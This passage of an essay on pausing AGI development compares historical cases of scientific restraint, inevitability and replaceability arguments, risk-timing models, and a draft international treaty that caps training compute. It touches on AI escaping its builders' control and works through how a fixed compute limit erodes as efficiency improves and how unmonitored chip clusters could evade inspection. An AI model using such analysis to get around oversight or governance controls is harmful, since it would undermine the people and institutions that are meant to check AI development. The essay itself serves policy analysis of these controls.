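Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the pact. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle, and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would honor an agreement that, as far as they knew, two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. The French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. They had also read a news report wrongly suggesting that Americans had already announced their result. On April 22 they published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. Their publication alone broke the pact, which had lasted a few weeks. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began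 in both countries.

The next attempt worked. In June 1940, as France was falling, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his place on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee approved the harmless ones and held the rest, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, with no help from the government. The discoverers of plutonium submitted their results to the Physical Review, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Inference (2021).

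Researchers disagree about how much the secrecy achieved. The reactors that physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few, and Columbia kept the figure secret. German physicists decided that carbon was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. Park, Herzele and Koeth recalculated the wartime measurements in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) and found that the German graphite really was too impure. It absorbed neutrons nearly twice as readily as the best American graphite, which was made from an unusually pure petroleum coke found in Pennsylvania.

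That weakens Weart's claim but does not fully refute it. The German physicist Walther Bothe had blamed most of the absorption on carbon itself, and a reliable American figure would have suggested to him that impurities were responsible. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes an earlier study by Grace, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may have made little difference, because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons.

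Szilard and Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, and the United States built it. They were protecting a lead in a technology they expected someone to build. The nearest equivalent today is an AI company that keeps its methods secret, which is quite different from halting development.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object that the gut bacterium *E. coli* might carry tumor genes into people. Berg put off that part of the work. By the summer of 1973 other laboratories had made gene splicing much easier, and scientists at a conference in New Hampshire asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger.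 In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium.

The moratorium covered only part of the field. Donald Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that the committee asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, to plasmids (small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) or to other viral DNA. The committee asked only that researchers carefully weigh any plans to splice in ordinary animal DNA.

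Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists resented it. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with 16 journalists watching, and agreed to resume the experiments under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

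Legislators proposed several laws to regulate recombinant DNA research, but none passed. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw its support from anyone who ignored its guidelines. The guidelines could be amended, and within a few years experience suggested that the dangers were minimal. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

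So the moratorium required little sacrifice, and it gave scientists time to write rules that researchers were willing to follow. Researchers were never strongly tempted to break it. Berg doubts that the same approach would work on later controversies. In 1974 the scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves, and they settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. Berg writes that later disputes often involve economic self-interest and nearly irreconcilable differences over values. He was thinking of stem cells and genetically modified crops, but his point about economic self-interest applies at least as well to AI.

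Critics also complained that Asilomar ignored biological warfare. Berg replies that the organizers had to concentrate on the immediate hazards of the experiments. The Soviet Union was by then secretly trying to use molecular genetics to make better weapons.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons program in November 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years. Britain proposed a treaty. The final text, signed in April 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. Milton Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site inspection and a ban on research from the British draft.

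At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own program. The program grew to 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that together could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to. Many of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes as a civilian drug and vaccine company that served as cover. The cover was good because the company's staff divided their time about evenly between new weapons and cures. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat.

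Exposure did not end the program. The director of a major laboratory defected in 1989, and American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close it. Gorbachev knew about the program but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but the officials who ran it kept their jobs, and talks on opening the military laboratories collapsed in 1996. The US State Department (2025) believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it. The department also accuses North Korea of violating the treaty.

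American deception may have made the renunciation harder to believe. After November 1969, a double agent was still telling the Soviets that the United States had a covert program, as part of a disinformation effort that the White House didn't know about until 1971. But after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the disinformation had not influenced the Soviet decision to cheat.

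Joy took this treaty as a model for giving up dangerous technologies, but the Soviet Union, which had the largest program, ignored it for decades. Still, the American and British programs ended, and Leitenberg reports that the Soviet program seems to have led to virtually no proliferation. A treaty can reduce the number of dangerous programs without stopping the most determined violator. That may be good enough for a weapon that only an army can use, but it is much less reassuring if a single secret project could cause a worldwide catastrophe.

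### Edited embryos and mirror bacteria

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. Many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with such an embryo, although no worldwide treaty requires them to. Grace finds this restraint notable because a country might expect to become more competitive by allowing the practice.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him almost immediately. Chinese guidelines prohibited what he had done, but the criminal law did not mention it, so in 2019 a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. An essay in The Guardian says that he is the only scientist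 to have genetically engineered humans, and that nobody has cloned a person, though it has been technically possible for over a decade.

The prohibition failed to protect the children. The punishment came after the edits, which nobody can undo and whose effects on the girls' health are uncertain. The prohibition seems to have worked better as a deterrent. A regulator can accept that record when each violation harms a few people, but a technology that could kill millions in its first accident would need controls that take effect before the harm.

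Scientists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognize molecules largely by their shape, so they might fail to stop it, and it could spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in the journal Science. They thought such an organism was at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to build one, and funders not to pay for the work, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had stopped her own work toward a mirror cell.

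Of the five interventions, the one on mirror life came earliest in the technology's development, before anyone could create such life. It has also required the least sacrifice, because the group did not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, which hold most of the foreseeable medical value. Two years of restraint is therefore little evidence of what will happen once somebody can create mirror life.

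### What AI has in common with these cases

People usually attribute successful restraint to four conditions: low military value, facilities that outsiders can see, few capable actors, and strong professional norms. The five cases meet these conditions unevenly.

| Case | Military value | Could outsiders see the work? | Capable actors | Professional norms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers | Very high | Only through publication | Few | Against secrecy until the war | Failed in 1939, held from 1940 |
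| Recombinant DNA | Little considered | Through grants and publication | Few, mostly with public funding | Strong | Held for months, then became rules |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | No, civilian work gave cover | Several states | Strong in public, absent in secret programs | Held in some countries, broken in others |
| Edited embryos | Low | Not reliably | Many | Strong | Broken, then punished |
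| Mirror bacteria | Probably low | Partly, through funding | None yet | Strong so far | Untested |

Visible facilities matter less than one might expect. Gene splicing needed only an ordinary laboratory, but it could be restrained because the researchers wanted to publish and nearly all of them depended on a funder that could cut them off. Biopreparat had dozens of plants and hid their purpose for years. Norms seem to matter a great deal, although they can also work against restraint, as the norm of openness did against Szilard's pact to withhold fission research.

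AI in 2026 meets some of these conditions. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and they need data centers that are hard to hide. The activity inside a data center is harder to see, as it was inside Biopreparat, so verifying an AI halt would require more than counting data centers. The small number of leaders is also less reassuring than in 1974, because other developers follow within months and some release models that anyone can run.

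The remaining conditions are mostly missing for AI. Governments expect it to be militarily important. AI researchers disagree about whether the danger is serious, and many of the people most worried about it work at the companies building the technology. Private investors supply much of the money, so no public agency has the leverage over AI that the NIH had over gene splicing. A government could gain such leverage by licensing the use of large amounts of computing power, but it would have to act over the objections of people who had already invested in AI.

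Maas also notes that governments have found it easier to abandon technologies that take a long time to build, have an uncertain payoff and earn nothing along the way. AI does not meet this condition, because companies can sell each model while they work on the next. Maas still thinks the record of restraint is better than one would expect from rational self-interest, and recommends keeping restraint available as a backup.

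In *What if we just…didn’t build AGI*, Nate Sharpe (2025) goes further, concluding from similar examples that inevitability is a choice and not a physical law. The examples refute the claim that people always build whatever they can, but they don't show that people could hold back AGI. Carl Shulman, who studies AI risk, replied to Sharpe that the American and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies if they come to believe that AI might overthrow them. He added that competition between the two countries means they would have to be more convinced of the danger before they acted.

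### Did restraint hold only where it was cheap?

A determinist can accept all of this history and reply that restraint held only where the payoff was small or a substitute existed. The founders of Mechanize make roughly this argument about nuclear power. The argument fits edited embryos, because any benefit to a country would take a generation to appear and parents can already screen embryos for many inherited diseases. It also fits mirror bacteria and fission. Fission had an enormous payoff and no substitute, and the research went ahead while physicists restricted publication.

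The size of the payoff can't fully explain the history of biological weapons. Nuclear weapons were an obvious substitute, which helps explain why the United States gave up its biological weapons. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and it expanded its biological program anyway. Leitenberg attributes the program's survival to a small group of senior scientists, military officers and defense industry officials.

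Recombinant DNA is the best counterexample. It has transformed biology and created an industry, and nothing else could have done the same job. Scientists expected it to produce important drugs, yet they stopped the experiments that worried them. A determinist can fairly answer that they stopped for seven months and gave up almost nothing. But they did delay work on a valuable technology with no substitute while people wrote rules for it, which is most of what supporters of pacing want for AI. The case offers little encouragement to anyone who wants AGI never to be built.

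The abandoned nuclear weapons programs are a harder problem for the determinist, since few technologies offer a state more power. Many of the states that abandoned them could rely on an ally's weapons as a kind of substitute, but only because other countries had already built the bomb. Their restraint shows that a powerful technology need not spread to everyone who could have it, but not that the first builders would have held back, and the first builders may matter most in the case of AGI.

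The determinist's rule also depends on people's judgment of the payoff, which can be wrong or change. An AI that escaped its builders' control would be worth less than nothing to them. Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, came close to making this point in a comment on Sharpe's essay. He argued that AI companies already have good reason to weigh the risk of a catastrophe, because it would kill their engineers and investors along with everyone else. He thinks they differ over how fast to go mainly because they disagree about the facts. If he is right, convincing evidence of danger could slow them down, which is hard to reconcile with his company's claim that the future will be much the same whatever people choose.

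## Whether inevitability, if granted, settles what to do

If weak inevitability is true, people will probably build AGI sooner or later. The second step of the argument is that the useful choice is therefore how to build it. The forecast doesn't support that conclusion without a comparison between what happens if people try to stop AGI and fail, and what happens if they never try.

### The idle argument

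An ancient argument for doing nothing also starts from inevitability. Cicero recorded it in *On Fate*, and *The Lazy Argument* gives the passage in Latin and English. According to the argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover with or without a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, a doctor can't help. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

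The standard answer comes from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate but rejected this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains that he separated outcomes that will happen whatever anyone does, such as a person's eventual death, from outcomes that come about through what people do. If fate includes a patient's recovery through treatment, it also includes the patient seeking treatment, and it can still be true that the patient would otherwise have died.

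Some versions of the argument are harder to refute. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one that Alexander, a later follower of Aristotle, used against the Stoics. But it targets the Stoic belief that causes determine every event, and forecasting AGI doesn't require that belief.

If AGI arrives, it will be a result of what people do, and forecasts of its arrival usually assume that governments won't intervene. A government that cites such a forecast as a reason not to intervene is reasoning like the patient in Cicero's *On Fate* who sees no point in calling a doctor because fate has already settled whether he will recover.

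People who want to guide AGI are less fatalistic than that, because they think its design is still open. Their view is closer to another Stoic image, a dog tied to a moving cart. The dog can trot along or be dragged, but it ends up in the same place. The Stanford Encyclopedia casts doubt on whether Chrysippus meant this literally, because deliberation would be futile if outcomes arrived whatever anyone decided. Whether the image fits AGI depends on who is choosing. A single start-up may be in the dog's position, because others would carry on without it. The American and Chinese governments together have more control over the outcome.

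The same forecast therefore can't be used to advise both. Anyone deciding whether to hold back needs to know how likely AGI is if they do and how likely it is if they don't, and an overall forecast doesn't give either probability.

### If we don't, someone worse will

A company can accept all of this and reply that, unlike a government, it can decide only for itself, and that if it stops, somebody less careful may take its place. Philosophers discuss this argument as replaceability. Tony Blair used it in July 2002, when he said that if Britain stopped supplying certain arms, someone else would. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes him and argues that even a moral theory concerned only with consequences cannot justify this kind of argument.

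The inevitability of a harm may sometimes excuse taking part in it. Taliaferro (2017), a philosopher answering a reader's question, allows that if nobody can prevent an injury, a utilitarian may consider it an open question who should inflict it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarizes Jonathan Glover's discussion of a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that someone else will take if you refuse. Glover defends judging such cases by their consequences alone. On that view the excuse can be good, but only if the consequences really would be the same whether or not you took the job.

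In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2014) works out when that is so. Suppose a doctor could save ten lives a week at a charity that would otherwise hire someone who saved nine. By taking the job, the doctor saves only one additional life a week. The same reasoning applies to harm. An engineer at a petrochemical company who causes no more pollution than a replacement would has made nobody worse off, and can make people better off by giving away much of the salary. MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than someone else would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

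MacAskill's argument depends on there being more applicants than jobs, and it is strongest when the person does no more harm than the replacement would. He doesn't extend it to careers such as contract killing. Bernard Williams describes George, who opposes chemical weapons and could take a job making them that would otherwise go to someone more zealous. MacAskill grants, at least for the sake of argument, Williams's view that George has a strong reason to refuse because the work violates his deepest commitments. An engineer who fears AI and joins a frontier company is in much the same position, unless the engineer sincerely believes the work serves his or her own deepest commitments.

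The engineer should also be less confident of being replaceable than the doctor. Top AI researchers are scarce, as the reported offers of over a billion dollars suggest, so the replacement may be noticeably less able. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, adds that a replacement usually leaves another job, which somebody else then fills, and so on down a chain. For example, if the engineer's replacement comes from a safety research group, that group loses a member.

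Starting a company is different because it adds a developer instead of filling a vacancy. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the main version of the model, each additional company makes all of them race harder. If one company slows to the pace that would be best for the group, its rivals also slow part of the way to that pace. This achieves much less than a rule binding everyone, but the rivals don't fully make up for the slowdown, as they would have to for the excuse to hold. Gan cautions that rivals could respond differently if the prize were structured differently.

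Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it changes what other companies do, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Anthropic has reduced the overall risk only if its influence on other companies lowers risk more than the faster pace raises it. Amodei thinks its record shows that it has, but he doesn't estimate either effect.

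Another problem with the excuse is that everyone can use it at once. Suppose only three companies can build AGI in the next ten years. Each says, correctly, that the other two would build it even if it stopped. It doesn't follow that AGI would be built if all three stopped, and a government with authority over all three can't use their excuse. It can point to companies abroad, but then governments face the same problem. Each company may also believe it is the most careful of the three, but at least two must be wrong.

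### A break-even calculation

A simple example shows what the second step still needs. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of the real risks. Let *q* be the chance that someone builds AGI despite suppression. Let *rS* be the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives in that way, and *rC* the chance under open, cooperative development, which the example assumes will produce AGI. If catastrophe is all that matters, suppression is safer when

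*q* × *rS* < *rC*

Suppose *rC* is 0.10 and *rS* is 0.20, so that AGI built despite a ban is twice as dangerous. Suppression is then safer if *q*, its chance of preventing AGI altogether, is above the break-even value of 0.5.

Never building AGI has a cost too, because people would lose its benefits. If that loss is *c*, measured as a fraction of the cost of a catastrophe, the expected cost of suppression becomes *q* × *rS* + (1 − *q*) × *c*. The break-even point is

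*q* = (*rC* − *c*) / (*rS* − *c*)

With *c* at 0.05, this is 0.05/0.15, or one third, so suppression now needs more than a two-thirds chance of success. If *c* is 0.10 or more, suppression can't be the better option given these risks, however likely it is to work.

If *q* is 1, AGI will certainly come. The loss from never building it no longer matters, and the choice depends only on whether *rS* is greater than *rC*. With *rS* at 0.20 and *rC* at 0.10, cooperation is safer, but if *rS* were 0.08, suppression would be safer even though it was bound to fail. People who defy a ban may be less careful than those they replace, which would raise *rS*, but a ban might also give people more time, which would lower it. We therefore can't conclude from the inevitability of AGI that trying to prevent it would make the result worse.

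A fair comparison also has to judge cooperation, like a ban, by how it would probably work in practice rather than by how its supporters hope it will work. The risk of 0.10 assumes that companies and governments do cooperate. If an attempt at cooperation had an even chance of collapsing into a race with a risk of 0.20, its average risk would be 0.15. Counting catastrophe alone, the break-even *q* would rise to 0.75.

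### What delay buys

A ban that eventually fails can still make AGI safer by delaying it. In the example, if safety research cut the risk by 10 percent a year, a seven-year delay would lower *rS* from 0.20 to slightly below 0.10. Suppression would then be about as safe as cooperation, even with *q* at 1. This assumes that the ban left safety researchers free to work and their work remained productive.

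*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) treats the second assumption as central. Extra time is valuable only if safety research done in that time reduces the danger, and nobody has measured how much it does. The paper distinguishes the danger of using a powerful model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each gain in capability. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, except to the extent that safety research reduces both.

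Gan works through a scenario based largely on the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to hold the monthly risk to about 1 percent with no more than a year of delay. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so the danger has to halve almost six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and the total is a little over 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

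One policy that can work is to do the safety research before developing more capable models. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a company that waits a year can follow its original path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use some of the rest for safety. In one version, this cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent. A delay of about a year could therefore matter enormously, though this result is reliable only if the assumption about safety research is.

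Delay can also increase the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model of competing companies, one more month at the racing pace lowers a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent. But if all the danger came at a constant rate from AI models already in use, slower development would raise the risk, because Gan assumes that the danger ends when the most advanced system is finished. A long halt before anyone has dangerous models is therefore quite different from slowing development during the dangerous period.

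### People who would die waiting

Grace's 2022 list of less altruistic motives for not slowing AI included the thought that our generation might die just before a utopia arrived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom treats that thought as a serious argument. About 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing, so Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

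He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If ageing stopped and everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching therefore lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The limit is so high mainly because the calculation assumes extremely long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

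Most people who want a delay don't want AGI never to be built, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Suppose the risk at launch starts at *p* and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it. The wait that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

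If the result is negative, launching at once is best. With a risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months.

That answer depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, meaning 2.5 percent of people die every year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, because most people now alive are far from old age. The model counts how many of them survive until the launch, so the higher rate greatly overstates the harm of waiting. Even allowing for the present population growing older, the realistic rate would lengthen the eight-month wait to roughly ten years.

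Bostrom's fuller models give less weight to distant years of life, so the death rate matters less. The waits below are from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. They are based on the assumptions that life is twice as good after a successful launch, and that people discount the future by 3 percent a year and are mildly averse to risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
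|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years | 46.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 7.2 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety work progresses quickly, and often pointless if it progresses very slowly. Waiting longest makes sense when the risk is high and falls slowly. Someone who starts with a 50 percent risk should therefore wait for years rather than go at full speed, unless safety work is making almost no progress. Bostrom adds that the best launch date differs between people, because those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one.

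The critics mostly object to what the models include and leave out. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that they leave out future generations, whose importance Bostrom did much to establish. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. In comments on the forum version, Jan Kulveit objects that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that the analysis treats these wishes as irrelevant. Oliver Habryka argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality.

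Bostrom replies that he was examining one moral view and wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth. He also argues that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Another participant cites a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes a related case against giving the risk of extinction extraordinary moral weight. Habryka answers that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. This seems right, and it means the models understate how long most people would want to wait. If future people counted equally, the effect would be far larger. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

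Bostrom's most useful suggestion for policy is that the best time to pause may be just after a system capable of AGI exists. He expects safety work to go fastest then, because researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. In his models, the best choice is often to pause for a few months or years at that point, and sometimes to hurry to reach it. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

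A late pause still requires that someone be able to stop. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind is for the leading developer to use up its lead by pausing, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months, and the pause would end when a competitor caught up. A longer pause would require an agreement, perhaps with American and Chinese inspectors checking that each other's largest data centers were idle. Governments would have to rely on those inspections when the temptation to cheat was strongest, and hurrying toward AGI would leave less time to set them up.

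## The case against suppressing research, and the replies

The third step of the argument is that attempts to suppress AI research will fail or backfire. The strength of this claim depends on what a ban would cover and who would join it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Goertzel (2023) replied in *Don't Shut Down AI Development* that China would not slow down and could fairly easily overtake the United States. He argued that anyone who honored the pause would lose influence over the technology, and that people would go without its benefits. He quoted the programmer Eric Raymond, who expected a moratorium to leave the strongest AI with "the most secretive and paranoid of power-seekers".

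Other critics say that a ban on research would deprive safety researchers of the models they need to study, let chips pile up so that progress would jump when the ban ended, require intrusive surveillance to enforce, and curtail free inquiry. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter is easy to criticize on most of these grounds because it was short and voluntary, and the letter did not explain how anyone would check compliance. A proposal designed to address these objections would be a fairer test of them.

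### The draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, potentially for decades.

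The draft defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a model will have that ability, so the draft limits the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a chip. It sets its hardware limits by comparison with Nvidia's H100 chip, sixteen of which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

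| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Small training runs | Below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

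The first limit is lower than the amount of compute developers were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another like it. The second limit exists because developers had already published the weights of many large models. Governments can't take those weights back, but they can stop anyone from substantially retraining the models.

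To train a model in the monitored range, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the training in writing, and either could refuse.

Each country would have 120 days to find every large cluster of chips on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement. To check what the chips were doing, inspectors could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared jobs. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Owners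 would have to switch off any chips that nobody could check.

Unlike the 2023 letter, the draft also restricts research. Members could not fund, teach or publish work that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training outside monitored facilities, or improve AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modeling, would remain unrestricted.

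Whistleblowers would get asylum, and a country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site to inspectors. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, even in countries that had never signed. The other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

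Each of these surprise inspections needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries also gather their own intelligence. But if one country suspected the other and was refused an inspection, it could do little except apply pressure or use force.

Scher and colleagues outline six stages. The first two consist of joint declarations, secure communication channels, confidential yearly disclosures about the most consequential systems, and advance notice of large training runs. In the third, negotiators settle the limits and test the inspections. The halt begins only in the fourth stage. The fifth is for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the sixth is for building it. The early stages closely resemble the cooperation and transparency that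 opponents of suppression recommend, so the two sides could work together for some time before they had to disagree.

The team has many doubts about its own plan. It calls its numbers guesses and says that governments do not yet have the political will. It accepts that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections might leak secrets, and that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating a rival's covert project and leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. It worries that a country that broke the agreement could move quickly by using existing chips. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the time it needed to a decade or more, but people would lose the use of today's AI.

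One of the draft's assumptions is already out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously able to do much of the research that leads to superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on detecting new training. They warned that once models could do such research, governments would also have to monitor how people used them, which would be harder and more intrusive. AI companies now use their models for this research. A halt that begins in 2027 would therefore have to be stricter than the one in the draft. This strengthens the case for acting early, but it also makes the agreement harder to enforce.

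### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that the computation needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If the legal limit is *C* and efficiency improves by a factor *g* every year, then after *t* years a run at the limit achieves what would take

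*C* × *g*ᵗ

today. With *g* at 3, the factor after four years is 3⁴, or 81. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then permit a model that would take 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP now.

The lower limits weaken just as fast. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and after about 4.2 years they would produce what a run at the prohibited level produces today. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, would now need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but after four years of progress they could do the equivalent in nine days. Regulators could lower the limits to keep up, but they would then have to monitor anything more powerful than a fifth of an H100, roughly a high-end gaming computer.

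The result depends heavily on the rate. The physicist Anthony Aguirre cites a rate of 2.5 for image recognition in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The estimate of three was published in 2024, before AI did much of the research. Progress has since sped up, so the present rate could be well above three. Amodei attributes the speedup mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. The last row of this table shows the result if the rate had doubled.

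| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective computation under a fixed limit after four years | Time until an unmonitored run matches today's prohibited one |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 39 times | 5.0 years |
| 3 times | 81 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times (hypothetical) | 1,296 times | 2.6 years |

Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer design alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of average progress. Regulators might have little warning of the next such idea.

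This is the main reason the draft restricts research. A limit on computation would slow these gains somewhat, since researchers could no longer try out ideas at full scale, but nobody knows by how much. Over one year a fixed limit weakens only threefold, which a cautious regulator could allow for in advance. A pause of a year or two could therefore probably work without a ban on research, though a pause lasting decades probably couldn't.

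### Rivals and secret projects

Scher and colleagues agree with Goertzel that a pause by one country would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide agreement, and expect that the United States and China together could persuade everyone else to stop or prevent them from continuing.

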